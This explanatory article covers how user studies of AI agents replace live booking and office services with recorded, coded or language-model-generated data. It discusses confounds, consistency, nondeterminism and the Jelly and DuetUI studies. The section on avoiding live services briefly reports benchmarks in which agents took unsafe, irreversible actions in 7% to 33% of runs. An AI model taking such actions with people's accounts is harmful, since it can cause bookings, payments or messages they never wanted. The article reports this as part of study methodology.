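# Simulated backends in user studies of AI agents: replacing live services with data generated by a language model

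## What a simulated backend is and why researchers use one

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text, decides on a step towards a goal, takes that step through other software, and reads the result before deciding on the next. Such agents book travel, fill shopping baskets and rearrange calendars. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how people interact with agents by giving participants tasks and comparing, for example, two designs for the screen that shows the agent's results. The tasks require data about hotels, products or appointments. A simulated backend supplies this data without contacting the real services, and in some recent studies a second language model generates it.

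### One request, four backends

Suppose a participant asks an agent for a hotel in Barcelona from 12 to 15 May, for under €150 a night. The language model inside the agent has no list of free rooms, so it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function (search hotels) and fills in the details (Barcelona, 12 to 15 May, maximum price 150). Ordinary software passes the message to an API (application programming interface), which defines the requests a service accepts from other programs and the format of its replies. The backend is the services and data that answer these requests, in this case a search program and a database of rooms. It returns a list of names, nightly rates and ratings, which the agent turns into a sentence or a row of cards. The participant sees only this output, so anything that returns a plausible list in the right format can replace the backend.

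With a live backend, the agent queries a real booking service during the session and shows the participant real hotels at current prices. Someone who makes the same request a week later may see higher prices, find the cheapest hotel full, wait six seconds instead of two, or get an error message.

Researchers can send requests to the real service before the study, record the replies and serve them to every participant. Two participants searching for a hotel then see the same real hotels at the prices of the recording day. But if one of them asks for a hotel that takes dogs and the researchers didn't record that request, the agent receives an error or the nearest stored reply, and works less well for that participant than for the other.

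A coded mock is an imitation of the service built from ordinary code and a database, with fixed rules. It might hold forty Barcelona hotels. A search filters them by date and price, a booking removes a room from the list, and the researcher resets everything before the next participant arrives. The mock can handle any dates and budget, including combinations its programmer never considered. But if the database doesn't record whether hotels accept dogs, a search for one that does will fail or silently ignore that condition for every participant who asks.

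In a generated backend, the tool call goes to another language model, the generator, which is instructed to reply as a hotel service would. The generator writes a list of hotels, including dog-friendly ones if the request calls for them. The cards look like those from the live service, but some of the hotels on them may not exist. *DuetUI* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a system of this type to plan a trip to Barcelona. Because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, two participants with identical requests can get different hotels at different prices. Researchers can prevent this by generating the data once, storing them and serving them unchanged to everybody. Like recordings, the stored data then cover only the requests that someone thought of in advance.

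### What can spoil a comparison

Suppose the study compares a chat window with a page of cards and asks people how much they trust the agent. Most of the cards group happens to come in during the week when a trade fair fills Barcelona's hotels. They see higher room prices and rate the agent lower. Price is then a confound, a factor that differs between the compared conditions and could explain the result instead of the factor under study. Data drift is this change in what the service returns between sessions. Latency, the time between a request and the reply (or its first visible part), can also be a confound if the booking service happens to be slow on the days when the cards group comes in.

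Methodologists sort such worries under three kinds of validity. Internal validity is how well a study supports the claim that the tested factor caused the difference, and the trade fair weakens it. Ecological validity is how closely the study's setting resembles the one its conclusions are about. It is lower when people choose among hotels they will never sleep in, with no money at stake. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what the researchers say it captures. A trust rating has little construct validity if it actually measures annoyance at prices or suspicion that the hotels are fake.

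Fidelity is how closely a simulated reply matches the real service's reply to the same request in the same state. If the real service has no rooms under €150 on those nights and the generator lists five, fidelity is low, even if the five look convincing. An answer is grounded if the data the agent received support it, whether or not those data are true. An agent that quotes €128 for the second hotel on an invented list has given a grounded answer about a Barcelona hotel that doesn't exist, so it can pass a check for made-up facts even though the generator invented all the data.

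When a study compares two designs using live data, randomly assigning participants tends to spread disturbances such as trade fairs and slow afternoons over both groups, so they add noise to the result without biasing it. With only a couple of dozen people, however, this balancing is unreliable, and noise alone can hide a real difference. Randomisation also doesn't help when one design sends more requests than the other and therefore waits longer on a slow service, because it is then hard to tell whether the design or the service is to blame. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes a parallel argument about automated tests of agents, which have no human participants. When search results and tool replies vary between runs, a wrong outcome does not by itself count against the model, and a controlled comparison needs fixed, replayable or otherwise matched conditions.

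### Reasons for avoiding live services

Hotel prices give an idea of how much drift to expect. *Dynamic pricing strategies* (Abrate and colleagues, 2012) tracked the price of a single room in almost 1,000 hotels in eight European capitals, from three months before the stay to the day before. Over 90% of those prices changed, according to *Are all online hotel prices created dynamic?* (Melis and Piga, 2016), which found less change in its own data. It tracked double rooms on Booking.com for the 70 days before each stay, in seaside hotels on Sardinia, Sicily, Corsica and the Balearics. Hotels with three stars or fewer, which made up most of the sample, seldom changed their prices, while four- and five-star hotels changed theirs far more. A study may therefore see little drift if all its participants look for a cheap beach hotel and it finishes within two weeks, but it will probably see a lot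 if they look for one of the better hotels in a capital.

Tasks also become outdated. The testers in *Fara-7B* (2025), who ran a web-browsing model on live sites without human participants, had to rewrite a task about a January 2024 hotel stay in Bali because the dates had passed. Two runs on the same day can also differ. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), also about automated tests, lists location, time of execution and temporary server changes among the factors that confound comparisons on live sites.

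A live service may also fail to respond. *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents offline copies of 153 websites for training and testing agents, reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one collection of live-web tests and that website changes had made 22% of another out of date. Both figures come from automated runs without participants. The first probably overstates the problem for a user study, because agents that reach a service through an authorised API meet no bot detection, and twenty-four participants send far fewer requests than a test suite. These agents can still run into an outage or a rate limit, which is a provider's cap on requests in a given period. Ordinary delays also occur, and researchers have separately measured their effect on participants' judgements.

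A service can also close permanently or become too expensive for a laboratory. PhocusWire, a travel-industry news site, reported that Amadeus, a large supplier of booking technology, would close its self-service portal for developers on 17 July 2026 and disable the access keys. Amadeus archived its public developer pages that day. It pointed out in a statement that its enterprise APIs remain available, but one consultant quoted by PhocusWire complained that nobody could now experiment without an enterprise budget. A hotel study using self-service keys at the time would have lost its backend before it finished.

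Researchers also use simulated backends to protect privacy and avoid irreversible actions, which better scheduling cannot do. An agent needs somebody's account to read a calendar or pay for a room, and a mistake there could mean a non-refundable booking or an email to the wrong person. Because of this risk, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, built coded mocks of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. In their automated tests, which had no human participants, agents with full instructions had unsafe-action rates of 7% to 33%, though more than half of the tasks were designed to test for such actions. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, ruled out live tools because of rate limits, possible changes to real customers' data, and the frequent lack of a separate test environment. They instead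 had a language model write the replies of 281 tools. Their tests also had no human participants, since a program played the customer.

### What each stand-in takes away

Most of these troubles vanish with any stand-in, and a generator brings some of them back.

| Issue | Recorded replies | Coded mock | Generated backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying delay | Gone | Gone | The generator has its own, unless the data are frozen |
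| Outages and rate limits | Gone after recording | Gone | Those of the model's provider replace them, unless the data are frozen |
| Cost | Fees while recording | Programming time | A fee or computing time for each generated reply |
| Changing data | Gone | Gone | Gone only with frozen data |
| Privacy | Remains if recordings come from real accounts | Gone with invented accounts | Gone with invented accounts, though requests may go to the model's provider |
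| Actions nobody can undo | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Requests nobody foresaw | An error or the nearest match | An error, or the condition drops out | A new reply, unless the data are frozen |

Code or recordings can give researchers more stable services than a language model can, so the wish for stability alone does not explain why they choose a generated backend.

Researchers use simulated backends partly to avoid the work of building a good coded mock. Li and colleagues checked their mock against replies captured from real accounts and fixed 11 recurring classes of bug in the process. *WebHarbor* took 57 contributors about five months. Coding agents wrote most of that software, and people mainly inspected it, on average in two or three rounds per site of one to two hours each. The inspection was necessary because 14 of the 26 sites in a pilot had broken or shallow interactions. Still, saving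 labour is a weaker reason than it used to be, since a laboratory that needs one hotel site and one calendar can now have both in days.

The stronger argument for a simulated backend is that it can answer requests nobody foresaw, which recordings often can't. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded calls to 993 real tools and replayed them to a small model in automated tests without participants. Of the 124,765 calls the model made, 33.1% matched a recording exactly, and a language model judged another 18.4% to mean the same as a recorded call. For 13.8%, the language model wrote a new reply based on similar recordings, and the remaining 34.7% received an error. Many of the rejected calls were probably mistakes by the model under test, because in failed attempts two thirds of all calls differed greatly from the recorded ones. But the researchers had derived the tasks from the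 recordings, an advantage they would not have if participants said what they wanted in their own words.

A generator can answer requests that recordings don't cover, but its answers may be wrong. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two methods in software testing, also without participants, on 110 scenarios in which one program calls another. One of the services declines any charge above $100, but replayed recordings approved a charge of $100.01 because they contained no refusal. Overall, recordings reproduced the values checked by the calling program in at most 1% of scenarios, partly because they lacked the contents of the replies. The generator reached 93% when it could read the source code of the service it replaced, and 18% when it could not. Researchers who imitate a commercial hotel site normally don't have its source code. Their generator will always return something for the dog owner,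 but it may not match what the real site would return. Each generated reply also took roughly 1.5 to 3 seconds, which brings back some latency.

### Hidden operators and cover stories

The practice of simulating a working system is much older than language models. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes the development of a calendar program that took plain English. Participants believed the program understood what they typed, but an experimenter in another room intercepted their messages and supplied the answers. At first the experimenter interpreted every message. Then, over sessions with 15 people, the experimenter stepped in only where the unfinished program failed, and extended its dictionaries after each session. Finally, six new participants used the program with no help. Kelley called this the OZ paradigm,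 and it is now usually called a Wizard of Oz study. The experimenter stood in for the program's language ability, while the functions that handled the calendar data were real code, written before the first session. A study with a generated backend does the reverse, pairing an agent that can process language itself with a simulated calendar.

*Wizard of Oz Studies* (Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, 1993) describes experiments that sometimes simulated both the language interface and the backend. One simulated a travel agency for holidays in the Greek islands. The hidden operator picked from menus, filled in an order form as the participant made decisions, and answered from about 40 pages of prepared text on resorts and hotels, which was meant to keep responses fast and consistent. When the team simulated an advisory system, the operator struggled to give the same answer to similar questions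 from different users, or even from the same user. A language model that generates backend data has the same weakness unless the data is fixed in advance. The team also dropped a tax-planning program, partly because people would not bring their private tax affairs to an experiment and a fictitious tax profile was a lot to learn.

*The development of a method for the evaluation of interactive information retrieval* (Borlund and Ingwersen, 1997) introduced the simulated work task situation to information retrieval, the study of search systems. This is a short cover story that gives a participant a reason to search. In one example, the participant is about to graduate and wants to know what employers in industry will be looking for. Everyone gets the same story, which provides control. Each participant interprets it in their own way and searches accordingly, which keeps the search realistic,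 according to *The IIR evaluation model* (Borlund, 2003). Only the participant's need is fictitious; the documents are real, and the participant can judge whether they help.

In a user study with a generated backend, the participant's need and the data are often both fictitious, and how much this matters depends on what the researchers measure. Dahlbäck and colleagues thought that someone pretending to buy a trip to Greece might look into fewer alternatives than a real buyer, because finishing the session would matter more to them, but that their use of pronouns would probably stay natural. By that reasoning, pretending should distort a test of how carefully people compare hotels more than a test of whether they can find the price filter. Borlund's safeguard was to have participants also search for something they really needed, as a baseline for the invented tasks. This safeguard loses much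 of its value when the hotels are invented, because a participant who really is going to Barcelona in May cannot book any of them.

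## How a language model answers in place of an API

The language model needs more than the agent's request to write a usable reply, such as a list of hotels, so ordinary code also gives it the reply format, any facts the researcher has fixed and, in most newer systems, a log of earlier calls. The code then checks the reply before passing it to the agent. Most published descriptions of this setup come from systems that train or test agents automatically, so the systems below had no human participants unless the text mentions them.

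### From request to reply

For the earlier hotel request (Barcelona, 12 to 15 May, under €150), the agent's tool call has to follow a schema. This is the tool's written specification, which lists the fields a call needs, their types (text, number, date) and the fields of the reply. In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail what can happen between the call and the reply. They built their generator at Apple to produce training data for agents.

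First, code compares the call with the schema. If the check-out date is missing or the maximum price is a word, the code returns an error message and the generator never runs. Some faulty calls pass this check. In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that expects a stock symbol (AAPL) and receives "Apple Inc.", which is text, as required, but useless to the tool. They had a second language model look for such mistakes, and it caught 63% to 71% of them, depending on which model they used.

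If the call passes, code assembles the generator's prompt. In Lee and colleagues' system, this contains the tool's specification, the details of the call, the agent's task, earlier calls to the same application with their replies, a made-up user's name and contact details, and the current date and time. Standing rules require the generator to keep to the schema, leave established facts unchanged and produce plausible values, such as dates in the right order. Another rule requires lists to mix relevant and irrelevant items. Without it, the generator might return three perfect matches, because the prompt includes the task, which a real hotel service never receives.

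Code then checks the reply against the schema. If a field is missing, the generator gets the list of errors and tries again. The same model, given different instructions, then compares the reply with the earlier calls, and any objection leads to another revision. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the run stops. A user study would need a gentler way to handle failure, such as an ordinary error message. *PhGPO* (2026) adds a small cleaning step that removes the explanatory phrases and formatting marks language models often put around data. The agent then receives a reply in the same form as one from the real API.

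These checks take time. In one half of their data, Lee and colleagues counted about one retry for every 25 calls. At that rate, 24 participants making 15 calls each would see about 14 retries. Each retry means waiting for the generator again, and these waits may not be spread evenly between the two groups.

### A room sold and searched for again

Suppose the generator answers the first search with three invented hotels: Hostal Mirador at €96 a night with five rooms left, Hotel Arcs at €128 with one, and Casa Llum at €142 with two. The participant books the last room at Hotel Arcs for three nights, for a total of €384, and then runs the same search again.

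In the simplest design, the generator writes every reply from the schema and the request alone. Its prompt doesn't include the first list or the booking. It may now drop Casa Llum, add a Hotel Brisa at €134, and list Hotel Arcs at €119 with four rooms left, even though Hotel Arcs has just sold its last room. The stay that cost €384 a minute ago now costs €357. The participant could reasonably conclude that the agent overpaid or that the booking failed, and rate the agent lower for a fault in the backend. Shin, Eslami and Sewak (2025), in *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite*, describe the same problem in a Google prototype of a computer desktop on which a language model generates every screen. Opening a folder twice could show entirely different contents.

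If the prompt includes a log of the session's calls and replies, the generator has the information to drop Hotel Arcs and keep the other two hotels unchanged. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the generator invented a food-delivery cart of five items with a subtotal of $112.45. The agent removed the two items that cost more than $20, and the next view of the cart showed the other three, with a subtotal of $58.96 and correctly recalculated tax. In the researchers' own check, a judge model still faulted about one in nine replies that depended on an earlier change. Agents trained on output from a version without the log did worse in all 28 comparisons.

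Another option is to store the first reply and return it whenever the same request comes back. This keeps prices steady, but the stored reply doesn't change after a booking. The second search still shows Hotel Arcs at €128 with one room left, so the participant can buy the same room twice. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a store, which Lee and colleagues criticise for this reason.

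### What two participants have in common

To compare two participants, researchers need sessions without contradictions and comparable data across both sessions. A design that prevents contradictions within each session can still show the two participants data that is too different to compare.

| Design | Hotel Arcs in the second search | Equal across participants | Different across participants |
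|---|---|---|---|
| Replies written afresh | Any price, any number of rooms | Reply format | Hotels, prices, delay |
| Written scenario | Sold out, if something records the booking | Facts in the scenario | Details outside the scenario, delay |
| Log of the session's calls | Sold out, if the generator uses the log correctly | Reply format | Hotels, prices, delay |
| Store of replies shared by all participants | Still one room | Replies to matching requests | Replies to new requests; delay, which nearly vanishes for stored replies |
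| Rooms and prices kept outside the generator | Sold out, if the update is right | Starting stock and prices | Details the generator adds, delay |
| Frozen data | Still one room, unless code removes it | All the data, and any delay the researcher sets | How often a request finds no data |

For the customer support study with 281 tools, Laskar and colleagues had a language model write each scenario in advance, with a made-up customer, a starting state and the state that a successful conversation should reach. The generator's prompt contained this scenario, the schema, the call, the conversation so far and any failures the researchers wanted to stage. It also included an instruction not to reveal the hidden notes to the agent.

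A hotel scenario could specify that Hotel Arcs has one room at €128 and that the first payment fails. Every participant who tries to book there then gets the same offer and the same failed payment, provided the generator follows the scenario. But if the scenario doesn't mention breakfast, the generator may quote one participant €9 and the next €14. The generator in *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) handles specified and unspecified details differently. When a request concerns stored facts, such as the seats left on a flight, it has to work out the reply from them, and otherwise it invents something plausible. A more detailed scenario leaves less to invent, and one that lists forty hotels with all their rooms is close to being the database of a coded mock.

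A log does much less to keep sessions comparable between participants. If two participants receive different first lists, each log preserves its own list, and the sessions stay different to the end. Consistency also depends on how much the log holds. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, add every reply to a shared history that goes into later prompts. Lee and colleagues include only calls to the same application, to keep prompts short and replies fast. With this approach, if the agent books through a hotel application and then opens the confirmation in an email application, the generator has no record of the €384 and may write a different amount. *PhGPO* passes on a shortened history of recent calls, so an early booking can drop out of it. Keeping the full history avoids both problems, but the prompt grows with each call,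 which probably slows replies for the participants who search most.

Lyu and colleagues wanted repeated attempts at the same task to receive the same data. Researchers running a user study want something similar for their participants. Lyu and colleagues' agents learned by trying a task many times, and good and bad attempts became hard to tell apart if identical calls returned different replies. The team considered using software to retrieve similar earlier calls and give them to the generator as a reference. But each task had only a few tools, and the store of earlier calls held about 30 on average, so they put the whole store into the prompt. The model then decided whether a new request meant the same as an earlier one. If it did, the agent received the earlier reply.

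In a user study with such a store, the second person to ask for a room under €150 would see the same hotels as the first. With retrieval, someone who asks for a room under €160 would probably see many of them too, though the generator doesn't have to copy its references. However, the first person would wait for the generator, while the second would get the stored reply almost at once. This difference in speed can affect judgements. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied visitors to a French government site that compares chatbots, and found that the same stored answers won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Researchers can reduce the difference by delaying stored replies for a few seconds.

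### Moving the facts out of the generator

Software can store the current state separately so that the generator doesn't have to work it out from a log. In *Gecko*, the state is a short text. If the text lists three apples in the cart and the agent removes one, a helper model changes the three to a two, and the next reply is based on the updated text. The helper is also a language model, so it can get the subtraction wrong. When an attempt fails, the next one starts from the same saved state. A study could likewise start every participant with the same rooms at the same prices.

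In *MCP-Persona* (2026), the language model writes a Python program for each tool in advance, based on the tool's schema and records of its behaviour, and the program then answers the calls. It saves changes between calls and checks, for example, that a calendar exists before adding an appointment to it. The program is in effect a coded mock written by a language model. A room that has been sold remains unavailable, and calls no longer wait for the model to generate a response. However, the dog owner from the previous section would again get an error message.

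In *Democratizing Tool Learning*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize environments made of code and databases for staying fixed once created. That is a fair criticism for training, since fixed tasks may be too easy for a strong agent and too hard for a weak one. But a researcher comparing two screens wants the environment to stay fixed. The researcher can also have code handle rooms and prices while a language model writes descriptions and answers unusual questions. The facts that matter most to the comparison are then the same for every participant at the start.

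*DuetUI*, the trip planner that had human participants, has some of these parts. Xu and colleagues gave each task a session number and a data store, and used schemas to keep the data format consistent across the system's agents. They mention in a parenthesis that language models simulate the external services, and leave the details to supplementary files. A session store can keep one person's trip coherent, but it does not by itself ensure that all participants see the same hotels.

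### Why temperature zero is not enough

One shortcut is to keep generating replies with the model but turn off its randomness. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. In theory, the same prompt then always gives the same reply.

A language model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports the company's test, in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. This occasionally changes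 which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts differ from then on. They first diverged at around the 103rd token, so a list of ten hotels is long enough that it could vary between requests. Once the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. A laboratory that runs its own model can do the same, but one that rents a model from a provider depends on the provider's software.

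Even perfect repeatability would only guarantee the same results to participants who send identical requests. Suppose one person sets a hotel price limit of €150 and another sets it at €160. On a real site, the second person sees all the hotels the first one saw, plus any that cost between €150 and €160. A language model generates a separate list for each prompt, so even at temperature zero the two lists may have no hotels in common.

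The prompts also differ in ways the participants never see. Lee and colleagues' generator receives the date and time, so two people who click the same buttons on different days send different prompts unless the researcher fixes the clock. It also receives the task and the earlier calls, so the participant's wording can change the data, as can an interface that encourages longer requests. Shin and colleagues say that lowering the temperature can make the generated screens worse, and they preferred to store each screen for the rest of the session.

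### Freezing the data

Researchers can avoid these problems by generating the data once and freezing it. Suppose they freeze forty hotels, after removing one with a negative price, and filter them with ordinary code. Raising the price limit from €150 to €160 can then only add hotels to the list. The researchers can also set the same delay for every participant, such as two seconds.

*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) used the technique for chatbot answers rather than for an agent's backend. It tested whether web search helps people notice false statements. The researchers stored answers from three language models to 54 questions, and each participant judged nine. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three search results chosen in advance, and a third could open a live Google search. All the groups saw answers from the same stored set, so random variation in newly generated text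 could not explain differences between them. The live search results could still change between sessions.

A less obvious drawback of freezing is that an oddity in the replies, such as a suspiciously perfect rating, turns up for every participant, rather than for just some of them as it would with fresh replies. The study then shows only which screen works better with those forty hotels. Preparing several sets and assigning them at random helps. *Catch Me if You Search* had 18 sets of questions and answers.

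### From the first simulators to the current ones

Using language models in place of real tools became common in 2023. ToolAlpaca used simulated API replies to produce training data. ToolEmu used GPT-4 to imitate tools so that researchers could look for dangerous agent behaviour without building the tools or risking real damage. For both purposes, it was more important that replies were plausible than that repeated calls returned the same reply.

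Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built *StableToolBench* mainly to make test results repeatable. They started from ToolBench, an older test collection that connected agents to thousands of online APIs. When they tried these APIs, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. They put a server between the agent and the APIs that first looked for a stored reply to the same call. If there was none, the server tried the real API, and if that failed too, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reply from the API's documentation and up to five stored real calls. The server then saved the new reply for next time. The stored calls showed the model what a reply should look like, but they didn't record changes the agent had just made.

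*Notation Matters* (2026) still used this design for its tests, with stored replies and a GPT-4 model for the rest, but newer systems have replaced most of its parts. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) replaces the general-purpose model with one trained on real API data, including about 110,000 examples from the store. In *GTM* (2025), Ren, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on more than 20,000 tools and report that it replies significantly faster than the real ones, which suggests that the generator's delay may become a minor problem. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) gives the generator the interaction history and a worked example of a similar task. The 2026 systems described above add checks and separate state, or have the model write code. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) instead uses real tools, selecting ones that work reliably through a common standard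 for connecting agents to software.

Most of this development served training, where the actual values hardly matter. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a weather tool that reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle. They argue that whether it is really raining matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, sends the right city and date, and reads the reply correctly. In a user study, however, a participant reads the forecast and decides whether to trust the agent, and a participant in Seattle can check the forecast against the actual weather.

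## User studies that ran on generated data

Jelly and DuetUI are prototypes that help people organise everyday tasks such as planning a trip. Their developers tested both on generated data and presented them at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Cao, Jiang and Xia (2025), in *Generative and Malleable User Interfaces with Generative and Evolving Task-Driven Data Model*, tested Jelly with eight people. Xu and colleagues tested DuetUI with 24 and cite Jelly as a precedent for simulating services. Both teams used the data to fill the interface they were studying, but some of DuetUI's participants took the data seriously enough to lose trust in the system.

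### Relevant information that may be untrue

The user types a goal into Jelly, such as hosting a dinner party. Language models turn the goal into a data model, which lists the kinds of things the task involves (guests, dishes, ingredients, shops), their properties and the links between them. Fixed rules turn the data model into panels, lists and maps, and a language model fills in the values. When one participant asked for the guests' dietary restrictions, Jelly added them and removed the dishes that violated them.

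Unlike DuetUI, Jelly has no separate service to query, because the models that design a panel also write its contents. Cao and colleagues designed the software to accept data from real services such as TripAdvisor too, but relied mainly on generated data because they were evaluating the data model and the interface. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, since whether dietary restrictions belong in the guest panel doesn't depend on whether the local shop stocks tofu. They call a connection to external sources the immediate next step.

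The eight participants were 21 to 28 years old, came from one large university and used generative AI every day. After a guided practice task, each spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks of their own choice, making at least two follow-up requests per task, and then filled in a questionnaire. Six strongly agreed that the information was relevant and two agreed. Two strongly agreed that it helped them achieve their tasks efficiently and six agreed. The study had no comparison system, so participants compared Jelly with chatbots and ordinary apps from memory. Unanimous agreement among eight people is weak evidence about anyone else. Even in a random sample, it would be compatible with an agreement rate of about 63% in the wider population.

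Generated data can be relevant without being true, and relevance is much easier to achieve. One participant mentioned wanting to stay on the beach in Hawaii, and Jelly listed beachfront hotels and beach activities. The same person asked for daily weather in an itinerary, and another received furniture grouped by style, with suggested vendors. A beachfront hotel is relevant to the first request even if it is invented, and a language model that knows the task tends to write only good matches. The relevance rating therefore supports the claim that Jelly's panels contained the right kinds of things, but not that details such as the weather were accurate.

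The other checks also did not test whether the generated values were accurate. In a technical test without participants, two coders rated the 197 kinds of things and 1,052 properties in Jelly's data models for 50 requests, and found about 94% of each necessary and expected. They judged whether a meal plan needs a field for calories, not whether the number in it was correct. In the user study, the team counted three failures among 120 follow-up messages. Jelly could not carry out one request for smaller text, and it failed twice on the same request for separate lists of activities. A wrong temperature would not have counted as this kind of failure. Cao and colleagues report no complaints about false information, but people exploring an imaginary trip for 20 minutes have little reason to look up a hotel.

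### A comparison in which one system had no service data

The DuetUI study was larger and had a baseline, Google's Stitch, which turns a written description into designs for app screens. Xu and colleagues chose Stitch partly because they could not obtain comparable research systems and because tools that write code were too slow and technical for ordinary users. Each participant picked one of ten tasks and received two more at random, then did all three on both systems. At least half of the ten tasks would normally need current facts, for example comparing phone prices across shops, finding a place to live or arranging a one-day trip. The team balanced the order of the two systems across participants and collected 144 sets of questionnaires.

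In the table below, usability is a score from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire. The satisfaction items run from 1 to 5. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two systems were equal.

| Measure | DuetUI | Stitch | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 73.65 | 63.5 | 0.002 |
| Task satisfaction | 3.70 | 3.25 | 0.005 |
| Sufficient and helpful information | 3.74 | 3.15 | 0.005 |
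| Effortless communication with the AI | 4.11 | 3.12 | 0.0001 |
| Predictable AI behaviour | 3.08 | 2.69 | 0.007 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 2.22 | 2.49 | 0.11 |
| Time per task, in seconds | 188.38 | 195.38 | 0.55 |
| Time spent on prompts, in seconds | 20.12 | 49.37 | 0.0003 |

Participants rated DuetUI as more efficient (3.83 against 3.40), but they did not finish significantly sooner. They spent less time on prompts but had more rounds of interaction with the system (6.91 per task against 2.36). In many of those rounds they presumably had to wait for a language model, and the published times don't separate waiting from reading and clicking. Some of the waiting would have come from the generated backend, so the study leaves open whether DuetUI would save users time with live services.

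Xu and colleagues used the simulation to avoid friction from unreliable APIs, but DuetUI was still unstable. In five cases it failed to produce valid output even after three retries, because of code that would not compile, badly formatted data or network trouble. One participant had long delays after starting several operations at once. Another wanted something that required outside data, which DuetUI could not access. Several pressed the button that regenerates the whole interface when they wanted to switch goals, such as from adopting a dog to adopting a cat. Most of these problems probably arose in the part that builds the interface, so neither real hotel data nor a coded mock would have fixed them.

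The baseline makes the information rating hard to interpret. Stitch only designs a screen, while DuetUI also fills it with data and completes the task. One participant said that DuetUI "basically gives me the plan directly", whereas Stitch designs a program that the user would then need to solve the problem. People would be expected to find more helpful information in a plan that lists hotels than in a design for a hotel app. The higher rating could be due to DuetUI's main idea, a loop in which the user's clicks guide the agent's next step, but it could also be due to the presence of data or to the fact that only DuetUI was built to complete the task.

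A better comparison would have been between DuetUI and a version without the loop, which generated its output in a single pass. The team had built that version for a technical evaluation without study participants. Two experts gave the full version an overall score of 4.11 out of 5 and the single-pass version 3.80, a difference that was not statistically significant on ten tasks. If the 24 participants had used these two versions with the same generated hotels, a difference in the information rating would have been evidence about the loop's effect, because any false hotels would have appeared in both.

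### Invented data taken for mistakes

Sixteen of the 24 participants talked about trust in their interviews. Eight participants traced their worries to earlier experiences with hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. But some of the distrust arose during the study itself, when participants mistook simulated data for factual errors. One said that incorrect information "directly led to the collapse of my trust" and that such trust is very hard to win back. Two others worried about outdated data, and prices that a language model writes from memory are likely to be outdated.

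This is the study's most direct evidence of how people react to a generated backend, but it is limited. Xu and colleagues did not give participants a trust questionnaire, so it is unknown how far trust fell or whether it ended up lower for DuetUI than for Stitch. They list the participants who worried about trust, but not those who saw a false value. The tasks took about three minutes each, so some participants may have accepted false values that they would have caught with more time.

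The participant whose trust collapsed also praised DuetUI for being very stable and producing a consistent interface each time, so this person could evidently judge the layout separately from the information in it. That is encouraging for researchers who only want to compare layouts, but it comes from one participant's interview, and a questionnaire item such as "I am satisfied with the system" doesn't let participants rate the two separately.

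Xu and colleagues conclude that simulation alone does not close the "trust gap", since hallucinations persist regardless of the data source. Their study cannot support the claim about data sources, because no participant used DuetUI with recorded or live data. The simulation could also have caused the errors that participants complained about. When a language model generates the hotel listings, an invented hotel is effectively a hallucination, and it would disappear if the agent queried a real service.

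An agent with flawless hotel data would probably still face some suspicion, and to that extent the DuetUI team is right. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) points out that participants' scepticism about generative AI, and their ideas of how it works, often shape their responses in user studies. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans search answers on topics such as vaccines and gun control. People trusted the same text less when it was labelled as AI-generated. But the DuetUI team can't say how much of the suspicion in its own study came from the generator.

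The team might be able to find out where the values that participants complained about came from without running another session. It had already matched the screen recordings to the system's logs, so it could check whether each value appears in the simulated service's reply. If it does, the generator invented it. If the reply contains something else, the agent or the interface changed it. A new study could give half the participants recorded replies from real services and the other half generated ones, with the same interface and trust questionnaire for everyone. The difference in trust between the two groups would measure how much the generated data reduced it.

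### Why the two kinds of error look alike

Participants can't do this sorting themselves. Suppose the screen shows Hotel Arcs at €128 a night, and a suspicious participant searches the web for it. The screen shows €128 in each of the following cases.

| What happened | What the web search turns up | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| A real service replied €182 and the agent misread it | The hotel, at €182 | The reply and the screen differ |
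| The agent asked a real service about the wrong dates | The hotel, at another price for the right dates | The request contains the wrong dates |
| The generator invented the hotel and the agent copied the price correctly | No such hotel | The reply and the screen agree |
| The generator invented the hotel at €182 and the agent misread it | No such hotel | The reply and the screen differ |

With a live backend, a false price is usually the agent's mistake, unless the price has changed since the agent looked it up. When the backend is generated, participants who discover that a hotel doesn't exist blame the agent, even though it did everything right. They also can't catch some of the agent's real mistakes, such as misreporting an invented hotel's price, because there is no correct price to check against.

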